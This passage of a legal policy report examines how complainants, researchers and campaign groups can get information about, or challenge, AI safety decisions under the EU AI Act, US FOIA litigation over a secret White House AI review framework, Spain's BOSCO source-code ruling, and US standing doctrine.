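Only the Commission enforces the duties of general-purpose model providers. Under Article 89, only "downstream providers", firms that build AI systems on a model, have a right to complain to the Commission about model providers. A reason for this choice is that model providers owe these firms technical documentation, and the firms are likely to notice when it is missing or wrong.

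A downstream firm that complains under Article 89 must identify the model's provider, describe the facts, cite the provisions at issue and explain why it sees an infringement. This is a heavier burden than an Article 85 complainant faces, but it brings no stronger right to an answer. The firm may also depend on the company it accuses, and Article 89 does not protect it if that company retaliates by cutting off its access to the model. Researchers and campaign groups can reach the Commission only indirectly, for example through a national authority, which may ask the Commission to use its powers.

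The Commission chooses the experts on the scientific panel for their knowledge and their independence from AI providers. The panel may alert the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a model poses "concrete identifiable risk" across the EU. The panel must give its reasons, and the Commission may then investigate. The AI Office has to report any measures to the European AI Board, where the member states sit, but Article 90 does not require it to explain inaction to the panel. The panel can also request information from a provider, but it must substantiate the request, and the Commission passes the request on only if it considers access necessary and proportionate.

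If the Commission investigates, it can appoint independent experts, including panel members, to evaluate the model. It can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The experts do not need an invitation from the company, but they work for the Commission on a question it has set.

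### Who counts as a qualified evaluator

Companies also let outsiders in under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign this voluntary code can use it to show that they meet the Act's duties. Its safety chapter covers models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale, and requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test them. Such evaluators must have:

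- significant expertise in the risk in question, and skill and experience in evaluating models
- suitable information security
- an agreement to protect commercially confidential information, if they need to see any

A signatory does not need outside evaluators if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already passed assessment. It also does not need them if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

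After release, signatories must give suitable evaluators free access for further testing and publish the criteria for judging applications. This resembles qualified access, since people can apply and know the conditions, but the company writes those conditions and decides who meets them. The Code gives rejected evaluators no appeal, though the AI Office can examine whether the company has kept its commitments.

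The Code also leaves the amount of access open to argument. A company can meet the standard of "appropriate" access through best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to three levels: black-box access with minimal information about the model, grey-box access with substantial information, and white-box access with comprehensive information. They suggest the lowest level for minor updates and the highest for large jumps in capability or when the release decision depends on the result. The scale is sensible, but signatories don't have to adopt it.

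Critics object that the Act has no counterpart to Article 40 of the Digital Services Act for researchers and civil society. The public can see a summary of the content used to train each general-purpose model and, once the high-risk rules start, will be able to see a database of many high-risk systems. Signatories of the Code also publish summaries of their safety reports where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Nobody outside the official bodies and their appointed experts can demand the underlying tests.

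Anyone can query a released AI model, whereas outsiders cannot see what a platform shows other people. A defender of the AI Act could use this difference to explain why outsiders need Article 40 of the Digital Services Act but no equivalent for AI models. The argument is fair for research on bias in a chatbot's replies, but querying a released model does not help someone examine an unreleased one, see how people actually use a system or check whether a company has doctored its answers.

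### Confidential files and requests without reasons

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities, certification bodies and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect confidential information. It covers trade secrets and source code, along with inspections, investigations, audits and public security. It makes an exception where EU trade secrets law permits disclosure, such as to expose wrongdoing in the public interest.

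Article 78 also requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data and to delete it once they no longer need it. This protects companies against leaks, but a researcher who asks years later why a regulator cleared a system may find that some of the evidence has been deleted.

Alongside this duty, Regulation 1049/2001 gives a general right to see official EU documents. Any EU citizen, and any person or organisation based in the EU, can ask the Commission for a document without giving a reason. The Commission normally has 15 working days to reply, and the requester can then ask it to reconsider. In principle, it must release the document unless an exception applies, and if it refuses, it must explain how disclosure would specifically and actually harm the protected interest. The exceptions include commercial interests and the purpose of investigations and audits, but neither applies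 if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

Article 78 does not automatically defeat such a request. When two EU regulations conflict and neither takes priority, the Court of Justice expects officials to apply each compatibly with the other. For some kinds of file, however, the Court has reconciled the regulations by letting the Commission presume that disclosure would cause harm.

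The leading case is *Commission v Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau* (2010), in which a German glassmaker sought the Commission's files on government subsidies. The subsidy rules gave interested companies no right to consult the file. The Court reasoned that general access would undermine that system, so the Commission could refuse the whole category without examining each document. The Court later extended this approach to merger and cartel files.

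The requester can rebut the presumption by showing that it does not cover a particular document or that an overriding public interest justifies release. LPN, a Portuguese nature group, tried to do so to obtain documents from an investigation into a dam, but in 2013 the Court ruled that general references to the public's interest in the environment were not enough. Requesters therefore need no reasons to ask for documents, but to overcome a refusal they must give specific reasons without having read them.

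The Commission has a good argument for a similar presumption in AI cases. For the systems that the AI Office supervises, the Digital Omnibus gives the company under investigation a right to see the file, on negotiated terms that protect other people's business secrets. It gives outsiders no such right. Article 78 also expressly protects investigations. The Court relied on a similar structure in the glassmaker's case.

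A requester could answer by citing *PTC Therapeutics v European Medicines Agency* (2020). A drug company tried to stop the agency from releasing a clinical study report it had submitted to get a medicine approved. The Court held that the agency did not have to presume the report confidential, and that the company had to explain specifically how its release would cause harm. A provider's safety tests have much in common with a clinical study, so by analogy the company that wants secrecy should have to justify it, at least once the regulator has finished its work. The analogy is weaker while an AI Office investigation is still open, because disclosure could interfere with the inquiry as well as with the company's business.

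### Appeals against certification bodies

A "notified body", an independent testing organisation approved by a government, must certify some high-risk systems before they can go on sale. The 2021 draft required member states to provide an appeal against notified bodies' decisions for "parties having a legitimate interest". The final Article 44 requires only that an appeal procedure be available, including against certificates the bodies have issued.

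The deletion means that outsiders, such as a patients' group contesting a diagnostic tool's certificate, no longer have to get past a restriction in the Act itself. The reference to issued certificates also helps their case, because a provider seldom has reason to appeal against a certificate it wanted, though it might object to the conditions attached.

But the final text does not state who may appeal, what they must show, who hears the appeal or how long they have. It also dropped the instruction to member states. The change therefore does not grant access as of right, and a government or a notified body could write the "legitimate interest" condition back into its own procedure.

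The appeal will also cover few of the systems that worry campaigners. Providers of AI for hiring, credit, education and most other sensitive uses check their own compliance, so there is no notified body decision to appeal. Notified bodies mainly certify some biometric systems and regulated products. They report refusals and withdrawals of certificates to the authorities and to one another, and a patients' group may not hear of these decisions.

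### The test for going to court

A person who wants an EU court to annul a Commission decision needs standing under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The person or company the decision is addressed to has standing automatically. Anyone else must usually show that the decision is of "direct and individual concern" to them. Direct concern means that the decision itself changes their legal position and leaves no other authority a real choice about how to apply it.

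Individual concern is harder to prove. The test comes from *Plaumann v Commission* (1963), in which Plaumann, a German importer of clementines, challenged the Commission's refusal to let Germany lower a customs duty. The Court held that a decision must affect the challenger "by reason of certain attributes which are peculiar to them", or because circumstances set them apart from everyone else as clearly as the addressee. Anyone could start importing clementines, so Plaumann lost. Under this test, a person is less likely to be able to challenge a decision if it harms many others too.

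*Judicial Protection in the EU Energy Market* (Burelli, 2026) describes two recent cases in which even large companies failed the test. The EU's energy agency had temporarily capped certain electricity prices at €15,000 per megawatt-hour, down from about €99,999. RWE and Uniper, two major suppliers, objected to the decision, which was addressed to grid operators. In June 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the cap affected the two companies in the same way as every other supplier, despite their size and investments.

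There are several ways round the test:

- **General rules.** Since the Lisbon Treaty of 2009, a challenger need prove only direct concern if the act is a general, non-legislative rule that needs no further measures to take effect. RWE and Uniper could have used this exception. They went to the agency's appeal board first, and by the time they learned that it was the wrong place, the deadline for going straight to court had passed.
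- **Subsidies and mergers.** A competitor may qualify if the decision substantially affects its position in the market.
- **Participation.** The article *Private Party Standing and EU Risk Regulation* (2017) cites the view of the legal scholars Joanne Scott and Susan Sturm that people with specific procedural rights to take part in a decision may also have standing to challenge it.
- **Environmental groups.** Established non-profit groups can ask the Commission to review an act that may breach environmental law, and can go to court over its reply.

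The last exception would fit an AI decision only if the group could link it to environmental law. Taking part in a decision may also not be enough to challenge it in court. Nancy Olivieri, a Canadian doctor who had led trials of the drug deferiprone, warned of its dangers and went to court when the EU approved it. According to *Private Party Standing and EU Risk Regulation*, the court dismissed her case because the authorities had considered her opinion and the approval had not damaged her reputation. Although her expertise was relevant to the drug's safety, she had no legally protected interest of her own.

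Burelli sees signs that the Court of Justice is becoming more flexible. In *Nicoventures* (2025), the court declined its adviser's proposal to overhaul the *Plaumann* test, but found that a group of tobacco companies had met it and overturned a lower court's ruling against them. That may help businesses with an unusual stake in a decision. It helps campaign groups that speak for the general public much less, because the test excludes widely shared interests. American courts focus instead on whether the person suing has been injured.

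### One decision about a model, three parties

Suppose the AI Office finds that a model gives too much help to people planning cyberattacks, and the provider offers to strengthen its filters. Under Article 93, the Commission can make that offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

The provider can discuss the problem with the office before any formal demand. If the provider offers no solution, the Commission can request measures, but it needs a "serious and substantiated concern" before it imposes safeguards of this kind. Article 94 entitles the provider to exact reasons, information about its remedies and normally at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect. The Commission must also share its preliminary findings before it imposes a fine. The provider can then challenge the decision in court, where judges can cancel, reduce or increase the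 fine.

A downstream firm sells a tool that tests companies' networks for weaknesses, and the new filters stop the tool from working. The firm may lodge an Article 89 complaint if it believes the provider has broken the Act, but a stricter filter is not in itself a breach. To have the court annul the decision, the firm must satisfy *Plaumann*. Its position is much like the clementine importer's, because other firms also build on the model and anyone could start doing so.

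The firm's best argument would rest on contracts signed before the decision. In *Piraiki-Patraiki* (1985), the Court accepted that existing contracts distinguished some Greek cotton exporters from others when the Commission allowed France to restrict imports. But the firm would also have to show that the decision changed its legal position and did not merely make its product worse.

A challenger would have only two months to seek annulment. The Digital Omnibus requires the AI Office to publish its decisions on commitments and breaches for the AI systems it supervises. Articles 88 to 94, which govern models, contain no such duty. A firm outside the talks might learn of the decision only when its product fails, although the time limit for an unpublished decision generally starts when the challenger learns of it.

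A campaign group that thinks the new filters are too weak cannot complain about the model under Article 89. It can complain under Article 85 about a product built on the model, ask a national authority to approach the Commission, or send its evidence to the scientific panel, but the recipients do not have to act. The group is also unlikely to get the decision annulled. When Pesticide Action Network Europe and beekeepers' groups challenged the EU's approval of the insecticide sulfoxaflor, the General Court found that the approval did not directly concern them, because it gave them no rights or obligations.

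If the group is an officially designated consumer organisation, it may be able to sue the provider in a national court, because the EU's law on collective consumer actions has covered breaches of the AI Act since 27 July 2026. But the group would have to prove a breach that harms consumers, and the Commission would hold much of the evidence.

The group can also ask the Commission for the evaluation and the correspondence about the provider's offer, without giving a reason. If the Commission still refuses after reconsidering, the group can challenge the refusal in the General Court without meeting the *Plaumann* test, because the refusal is addressed to it. It can also complain free of charge to the European Ombudsman, whose recommendations are not binding. However, the group almost certainly has no right to sue over the safety decision that these documents would explain.

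## Public records requests: the unpublished US review framework and Spain's BOSCO code

Requesters do not have to give a reason under freedom of information laws in the United States and Spain or under the EU's rules on official documents, and the government must justify a refusal. Two requests under the American and Spanish laws have reached the courts. An American campaign group asked how the White House reviews AI models before their release and has so far received nothing. A Spanish foundation won the right to read the source code of a program that decides who gets help with electricity bills, after seven years.

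### A framework that only some companies have seen

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities and deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Within the same 60 days, they had to set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to such a model before anyone else outside the company gets it. "Trusted partners" can then use the model ahead of the public. The order rules out a compulsory licence for new models, but an analysis on the legal news site Mondaq suggests that developers who stay out of the framework may risk national security scrutiny and damage to their reputations.

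Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department's export control bureau gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It could do this without anyone's agreement. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the bureau relied on an export control power that nobody had used on an AI model before. Access to Mythos 5 returned first for a group of trusted partners, whose names and selection criteria remain secret, and the bureau lifted all the controls on 30 June.

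The White House finished the voluntary framework around 1 August and discussed it with invited companies on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the text and that the order does not require it to. Uninvited companies did not learn what was in it.

Most of what the public knows comes from people close to those meetings. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended, and that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" was clearly defined. Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models that are nearly ready to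 launch. The government would hold the models in high-security environments and log all access while officials from several parts of the administration reviewed them. The company's own staff might face limits on using the models during the review.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to fall outside the framework. That spares their developers a review, but some developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. They can't easily judge how serious this risk is because they haven't seen the rules.

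A White House official defended the secrecy by saying that the fact that things are unclassified "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The White House has also argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. This is a reasonable argument for hiding the tests. If they were public, developers could prepare for them and a hostile government could learn which capabilities most worry American officials. The argument is harder to apply to the rules on who takes part, how long a review lasts and how a company becomes a trusted partner.

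On 9 September, 28 organisations asked the president in a letter to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group, led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold parts of it. They objected mainly that the public cannot hold the government to account for rules it cannot read, that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress needs to see it before writing a law. In August, a group of senators had already asked the administration to explain its policy in an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

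Neither letter obliged the White House to do anything. Publication elsewhere in the government was also shrinking. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had stopped publishing its research. Unlike the letters, a freedom of information request creates a legal duty to answer.

### What the Freedom of Information Act requires

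Under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), any person can request a record from a federal agency. The Act does not cover Congress, the courts or the National Security Council, which an appeals court ruled in 1996 was not an agency. The White House can therefore keep some documents beyond the reach of FOIA requests by holding them at the Council. The review framework was easier to request because several agencies covered by the Act had worked on it.

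An agency normally has 20 working days to decide on a request. It may withhold a record only under one of nine exemptions. Since 2016, it must also reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, unless another law prohibits disclosure. It must release any part of the record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. If the requester sues, the agency has the burden of justifying its refusal, and the judge considers the matter afresh. The requester does not need to show the kind of personal injury required to sue over the safety decision itself.

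Only the government, however, has read the documents. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), a federal appeals court in Washington tried to solve this problem by requiring agencies to itemise what they withhold. The resulting list, now called a Vaughn index, must describe each record or withheld portion and explain which exemption applies and why. The requester can then challenge specific claims, and the judge can read the documents in private if the descriptions are inadequate.

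When an agency withholds records on national security grounds, judges usually accept its sworn explanation if it is detailed, plausible and consistent with the rest of the evidence. The government must justify withholding any document, classified or not, but it can do so much more easily for a classified one.

### From the request to the lawsuit

On 7 August 2026, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent the same request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy from within the White House; the Office of Science and Technology Policy; the Treasury; and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) listed six categories of records: the text of the review framework, the companies involved and the legal authority for it, and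 the terms, companies and legal authority for a related programme called GOLD EAGLE.

GOLD EAGLE is a clearinghouse through which the government and industry share information about software vulnerabilities. The White House announced it in July but did not name the participating companies. To avoid a dispute over secrets, the group did not request the classified benchmarks or the thresholds for covered models. It also asked the agencies to expedite the request and waive their fees.

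The cyber director's office replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources to search for and review the records. From April to June it received 13 requests, processed 110 and still had a backlog of 144 (Office of the National Cyber Director, 2026). It proposed its first FOIA regulations only in March. But the most important document in the request was short, recent and already in the hands of several companies, so a lack of staff is a weak explanation for failing to find it.

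The Treasury and the export control bureau did not answer the group's requests for faster processing within the ten days the law allows. The science office told the group to send its request by another route, which restarted the response period on 25 August. Protect Democracy sued all four agencies in the federal court in Washington on 1 September. The ordinary deadline for three of them was still three days away, so its most immediate complaint was that they had not agreed to process its requests faster.

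### Proving urgency and harm

A requester does not have to explain anything unless they want to go ahead of others, which requires showing a "compelling need". To show this, a group like Protect Democracy must prove that its main activity is spreading information to the public and that it is urgent to inform people about something the government is doing. The court asks whether the subject is a matter of current urgency and whether delay would harm a significant interest.

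Protect Democracy could meet the first condition fairly easily. Its lawyers' *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (Florence, El-Mallawany and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier rulings that the group qualified and a newsletter with about 48,000 subscribers. An academic who wanted the framework for a research project might not qualify, and most companies that build products on AI models would not. Requesters who don't qualify can ask for the same document, but they have to wait their turn.

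The group also asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that takes effect before the case is decided. It wanted the agencies to finish their searches by 15 September and, by 30 September, hand over the records or justify withholding them. A plaintiff seeking such an order must show that it will probably win, that it will otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment cannot repair, and that the order would serve the public interest without substantially injuring others. The group's lawyers conceded that such injunctions are uncommon in FOIA cases, but cited several in which courts had ordered agencies to act before a deadline, such as the end of the 2020 census.

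This is why a law that asks for no reasons produced a pile of sworn statements about reasons:

- **A publisher.** Hendrix (2026), in *Declaration of Justin Hendrix in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, explained that his news organisation, Tech Policy Press, could not check officials' claims against the text. It also could not investigate whether companies close to the government had received special access. He did not allege that they had.
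- **A state senator.** Josh Becker of California wanted to know whether a state bill on AI standards would conflict with the federal rules. He said that "the Legislature cannot harmonize with what it cannot see".
- **A company founder.** Arthur Rothrock's firm, Legion LegalTech, sells litigation software built on frontier models. It lost access to two Anthropic models in June without notice. He did not know whether his competitors were trusted partners, or how his own firm could apply.
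- **Investors.** Tom Chavez, who founds and funds start-ups, said that his firm was about to finance two AI companies under rules it could not read. Griff Bohm, who invests in companies that test and certify AI systems, said that investors can put a price on burdensome rules but not on unknown ones.

The statements are good evidence that the secrecy does harm, but weaker evidence that the harm justifies an emergency order. The investors and Rothrock describe harm to their businesses, but the injunction test is about irreparable harm to the plaintiff, Protect Democracy, which had no plans to invest. Protect Democracy had to argue that it would be harmed by losing the chance to inform a debate while the debate was still going on. Courts have accepted that argument before, but mostly when there was a fixed event such as an election.

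The group's dates were also less firm than it needed. California's constitution generally bars legislators from passing ordinary bills on or after 1 September in even-numbered years, and the group filed its motion that day. The senator had therefore probably already voted, though the state would still have to implement any new law. GOLD EAGLE depended on legal protections for companies that share cyber information. These were due to expire on 30 September, but the Senate had already voted to extend them to December, and Protect Democracy's lawyers expected the House to agree.

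The strongest argument for speed did not depend on a single deadline. Developers release new models every few weeks or months, and the government may apply the framework to each one. If the group received the text a year later, it would learn the rules only after many models were already on sale. A test based on one decisive date does not handle this gradual harm well, and most AI oversight is likely to involve it.

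The two sides reached an agreement in September. In a joint report to the court on the 15th, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. It dropped its request for lists of the companies that took part in either programme or that the government had considered for them.

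### Thirty records and no disclosure

The government answered on 30 October, twelve weeks after the request. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and its Vaughn index, which Protect Democracy has published. The agencies found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page. They said they could not reasonably separate any part for release.

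| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of the executive order, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies naming trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index listed no record of GOLD EAGLE's terms. Protect Democracy could argue that the agencies had not searched thoroughly, but they would only have to show that their search was reasonable.

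**Exemption 1** protects information that officials have properly classified in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. The government warned in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This is hard to reconcile with the official who described the framework as unclassified in August. The official may have been wrong, the final text may contain some classified passages, or someone may have classified it later. The 2009 executive order on classified information lets officials classify a document after somebody requests it, but a senior official must take part personally and consider each document separately.

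If the whole framework is classified, the government may also have to explain how it could brief company staff on it, since only people with a security clearance should see classified material. If only parts are classified, the agencies should release the rest. It would be unusual for seven pages to contain no sentence that could be released separately, such as one on the length of a review, which the executive order already gives.

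**Exemption 3** covers information that another statute requires or allows the government to keep secret. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects "cyber threat indicators" (such as details of a software flaw) and "defensive measures" (such as a method for blocking an attack) that companies share with the government. It is hard to see how either term could cover a framework that the government wrote itself, or a list of organisations allowed to use a model. Based on the public description, this looks like the weakest of the four claims.

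**Exemption 4** protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtains from a person or company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use by holding that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The agencies say they derived the list of trusted partners from customer lists that AI companies submitted in confidence.

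A company's customer list is a typical example of confidential business information, so this claim has some force. But the records are messages in which the government tells the companies which partners it has cleared. Protect Democracy can argue that clearance is a government decision, not information that came from the companies. The public interest in that decision is high because an organisation on the list gets to use a powerful model before its competitors do. However, FOIA does not let a court weigh that interest against Exemption 4. If the information fits the exemption and its release would cause foreseeable harm, the government can withhold it.

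**Exemption 5** covers internal government documents that a court would not normally make an agency hand over to an opponent in litigation. The government claims three privileges under it. The deliberative process privilege protects advice given before a decision, attorney-client privilege protects legal advice, and the presidential communications privilege protects communications with the president and close advisers.

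The claim is strong for the draft executive order, because a draft comes before the decision and this one includes a discussion of legal authority between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch. But the government also cites this draft as its record of the legal authority for both programmes. The agencies identified no finished document that explains the legal basis for the review, so the public cannot read it.

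Other requesters have met similar refusals. Cato Institute's *Why Is President Trump’s DOJ Protecting Biden’s CBDC Plan?* (2026) describes a November 2022 request for the Justice Department's analysis of whether the government needed new legislation to issue a digital dollar. The department found the analysis in 2024 and refused to release it, citing the deliberative process and attorney-client privileges. The think tank sued, and the case was dismissed in 2026.

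Exemption 5 is less convincing for the framework itself. The deliberative process privilege does not normally protect a finished policy that the government has put into use. The exemption also applies only to documents within or between agencies, and the White House had gone over this one with companies that have their own interests in it. The presidential communications privilege may be more useful to the government because it can cover final documents. But in *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a judge in the same court ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid. The judge held that the privilege did not cover the directive because the government had distributed it widely within the executive branch as a policy to be carried out. The White House had discussed the framework with people outside the government.

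The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* said the refusal came despite the September agreement. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions. In a typical FOIA case, each side asks the judge to decide without a trial, based on the index and sworn statements. The government has to justify each exemption it claims, but Protect Democracy has to argue against it from a list of titles, dates and page counts.

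The agencies answered much sooner than the cyber director's backlog would suggest, and the lawsuit probably helped. A requester without lawyers who sent the same letter on the same day might still be waiting. Even with outside counsel and six sworn statements, this requester has learned little more than the framework's title, date and length.

### Civio's request for the BOSCO code

The Spanish case concerned a much simpler system. Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills, called the *bono social*. People apply to an electricity supplier, which uses a government program called BOSCO to check whether they qualify, based on criteria such as income and family size. Civio, a foundation that does investigative journalism and campaigns for open government, suspected that BOSCO was rejecting eligible people.

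In 2018 Civio asked the responsible ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, test results, source code and any other documents that would explain how it worked. Under Spain's 2013 transparency law, an authority that invokes one of the law's limits on access must justify doing so in the particular case and consider whether a greater interest favours disclosure. But if the authority does not reply by the deadline, the law treats its silence as a refusal, and it is up to the requester to challenge it.

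The ministry did not reply in time, so Civio complained to the Council of Transparency and Good Governance, the independent body that reviews such refusals. In February 2019 the Council ordered the ministry to provide the specification, the test results and similar documents, but not the source code, which it considered protected by intellectual property rights. Civio said the technical documents it obtained revealed errors affecting people entitled to the discount, including some who received widows' pensions. Civio went to court to get the source code.

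Civio lost twice. A central administrative court rejected its claim in December 2021, and the National High Court rejected its appeal in April 2024. The government had two main objections:

- **Copyright.** The state owned the rights in the program, and the transparency law lists intellectual property among the interests that can limit access.
- **Security.** Attackers could study the code for weaknesses and use them against a system that handles sensitive information about people's incomes and families.

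The first court also thought that Civio did not need the code to protect anybody's rights. It reasoned that the legality of a decision on the discount depended on the regulations and that the program was only a tool, so an applicant who had been wrongly refused could challenge the refusal under the regulations. An individual applicant can do that, but the remedy is less helpful if the program makes the same mistake in thousands of cases, because most of those people will assume that the computer applied the rules correctly and will never challenge the result.

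In judgment 1119/2025 of 11 September 2025, the Supreme Court overturned the rulings and recognised Civio's right to the source code. It held that access to public information is a constitutional right that people can enforce against the authorities, and not only a general principle of good administration. The right matters particularly when authorities use automated systems to decide on social benefits. People must be able to understand how such a system works, which can require access to the source code to check whether it applies the law correctly.

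On copyright, the court weighed the state's ownership against other interests. The government had created BOSCO to carry out a public function, so it stood to lose little commercial value, while Civio wanted to check that the function was carried out lawfully. On security, the court did not accept that a general risk of attack justified keeping the whole program secret. It noted that disclosure can also improve security, since outside experts may find weaknesses the authorities have missed. A secret program can have the same weaknesses, and the people most motivated to look for them may be attackers.

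The court could weigh the interests because Spanish law requires authorities to consider a superior public interest. Under most FOIA exemptions, Protect Democracy cannot ask an American judge to balance interests this way. It has to show that the records do not fit the exemptions, or that disclosure would do no foreseeable harm. The security claims also differ, since the Spanish government argued that hackers might exploit its code, while the US government has invoked classification, on which judges defer to it.

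The judgment is most useful for programs like BOSCO, which apply fixed rules that a programmer can read line by line. The British welfare department's fraud model learned its patterns from past claims, so its source code alone would probably not show why it picks out one claimant and not another. A challenger would also need the trained model and perhaps the data, which contains other people's personal information. A privacy objection to releasing that data would be much stronger than any objection the Spanish government could raise to releasing BOSCO's code.

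## Suing over AI safety decisions in US courts

Someone who sues over a safety decision has to prove personal harm, unlike a requester who is refused a record. Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", which the courts take to mean that a plaintiff needs standing. The plaintiff must prove that the injury is real but, unlike under the EU's *Plaumann* test, may share it with millions of people.

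### Injury, causation and redress

The leading case is *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to consult wildlife officials about projects that may threaten a species. The Interior Department decided that this duty did not cover projects abroad, and Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group, sued. One member swore that she had visited crocodile habitat in Egypt, and another that she had visited elephant and leopard habitat in Sri Lanka. Both said they intended to return, but neither had a date in mind. The Supreme Court held that such "some day" intentions were not enough to give the group standing to sue.

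Under *Lujan*, every plaintiff must prove an injury that is concrete, personal and either present or imminent. The plaintiff must also show that the challenged conduct caused the injury and that a favourable ruling would probably remedy it. Lawyers call these elements injury, causation and redress.

Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion explained why some plaintiffs find this much easier than others. If the plaintiff is the object of the government's action, there is usually "little question" that the action caused an injury and that cancelling it would help. If the plaintiff objects to how the government regulates somebody else, or fails to, standing is "substantially more difficult" to establish. The harm then depends on what that person chooses to do, so the plaintiff needs evidence about those choices.

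A group can sue on behalf of its members if at least one of them would have standing. In *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2002), Chief Judge Ginsburg explained what proof of standing the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, expects. The agency had exempted a sludge containing arsenic and dioxin from its hazardous waste rules if producers sent it to landfill. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, gave the court 28 addresses of members and 33 maps showing that each address lay within five miles of a plant or landfill. It also submitted a professor's statement, reused from another case, that did not mention the sludge. The group lost because it had not shown that the members still lived at those addresses, or that living within five miles created a "substantial probability" of harm. A challenger whose standing is not self-evident must now normally file its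 proof with its opening brief.

Ginsburg thought this burden fair because the challenger usually has the relevant facts, and an agency would otherwise have to "flail at the unknown". A group does know where its members live, but if it is worried about an AI model, it must also show how likely the model is to hurt one of them, and the best evidence of that is often in the developer's own tests.

A statistical estimate of harm can be enough to give a group standing to sue. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit let the Natural Resources Defense Council challenge an EPA rule on a chemical that damages the ozone layer, after the group's expert calculated that the rule would cause skin cancer in two to four of its nearly half a million members. An AI safety group would struggle to produce a comparable estimate for the release of one model.

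### The abortion pill and the fuel producers

The closest precedent for a safety group that wants to reverse the clearance of an AI model is *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). Doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion challenged Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decisions that made the abortion drug mifepristone easier to obtain. The doctors did not prescribe the drug, and the FDA required nothing of them. The plaintiffs had unsuccessfully petitioned the agency to tighten its rules.

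The doctors argued that they might have to treat women with complications, against their conscience, and that this would take time and money. Their associations had also spent money on studying the drug and campaigning against the FDA's decisions. The Supreme Court unanimously found no standing. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that federal law already let doctors refuse to take part in abortions, and that the link between looser rules and a particular doctor's workload was too speculative. He also wrote that the argument had no natural limit, since it would let firefighters sue over looser building codes and teachers sue over immigration policies that filled their classrooms. He added that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". Even if this meant that nobody could sue, objectors could still petition the agency, lobby Congress or vote.

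Hospital security staff who expect more attacks after the release of a model with strong hacking skills are much like the firefighters in Justice Kavanaugh's example, who can't sue over relaxed building codes just because they expect more fires. A nonprofit that spends its grants on testing the model probably lacks standing too, because it chose to spend the money.

A year later, however, the court let companies challenge a rule that did not bind them. The EPA had allowed California to require carmakers to sell more electric vehicles and fewer petrol ones. Fuel producers sued, and in 2024 the D.C. Circuit ruled that they lacked standing because they had not shown that carmakers would change their plans if the rules were struck down. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by 7 votes to 2 in *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* on 20 June 2025. Kavanaugh, again writing for the court, held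 that judges may draw "predictable, commonsense inferences" about how regulated companies will react. *Supreme Court Clarifies Standing for Regulatory Challenges* (Pilchen and Bunger, 2025) singles out that phrase as the core of the ruling. Rules designed to reduce petrol use would presumably reduce petrol sales, and the producers did not need sworn statements from carmakers to prove it.

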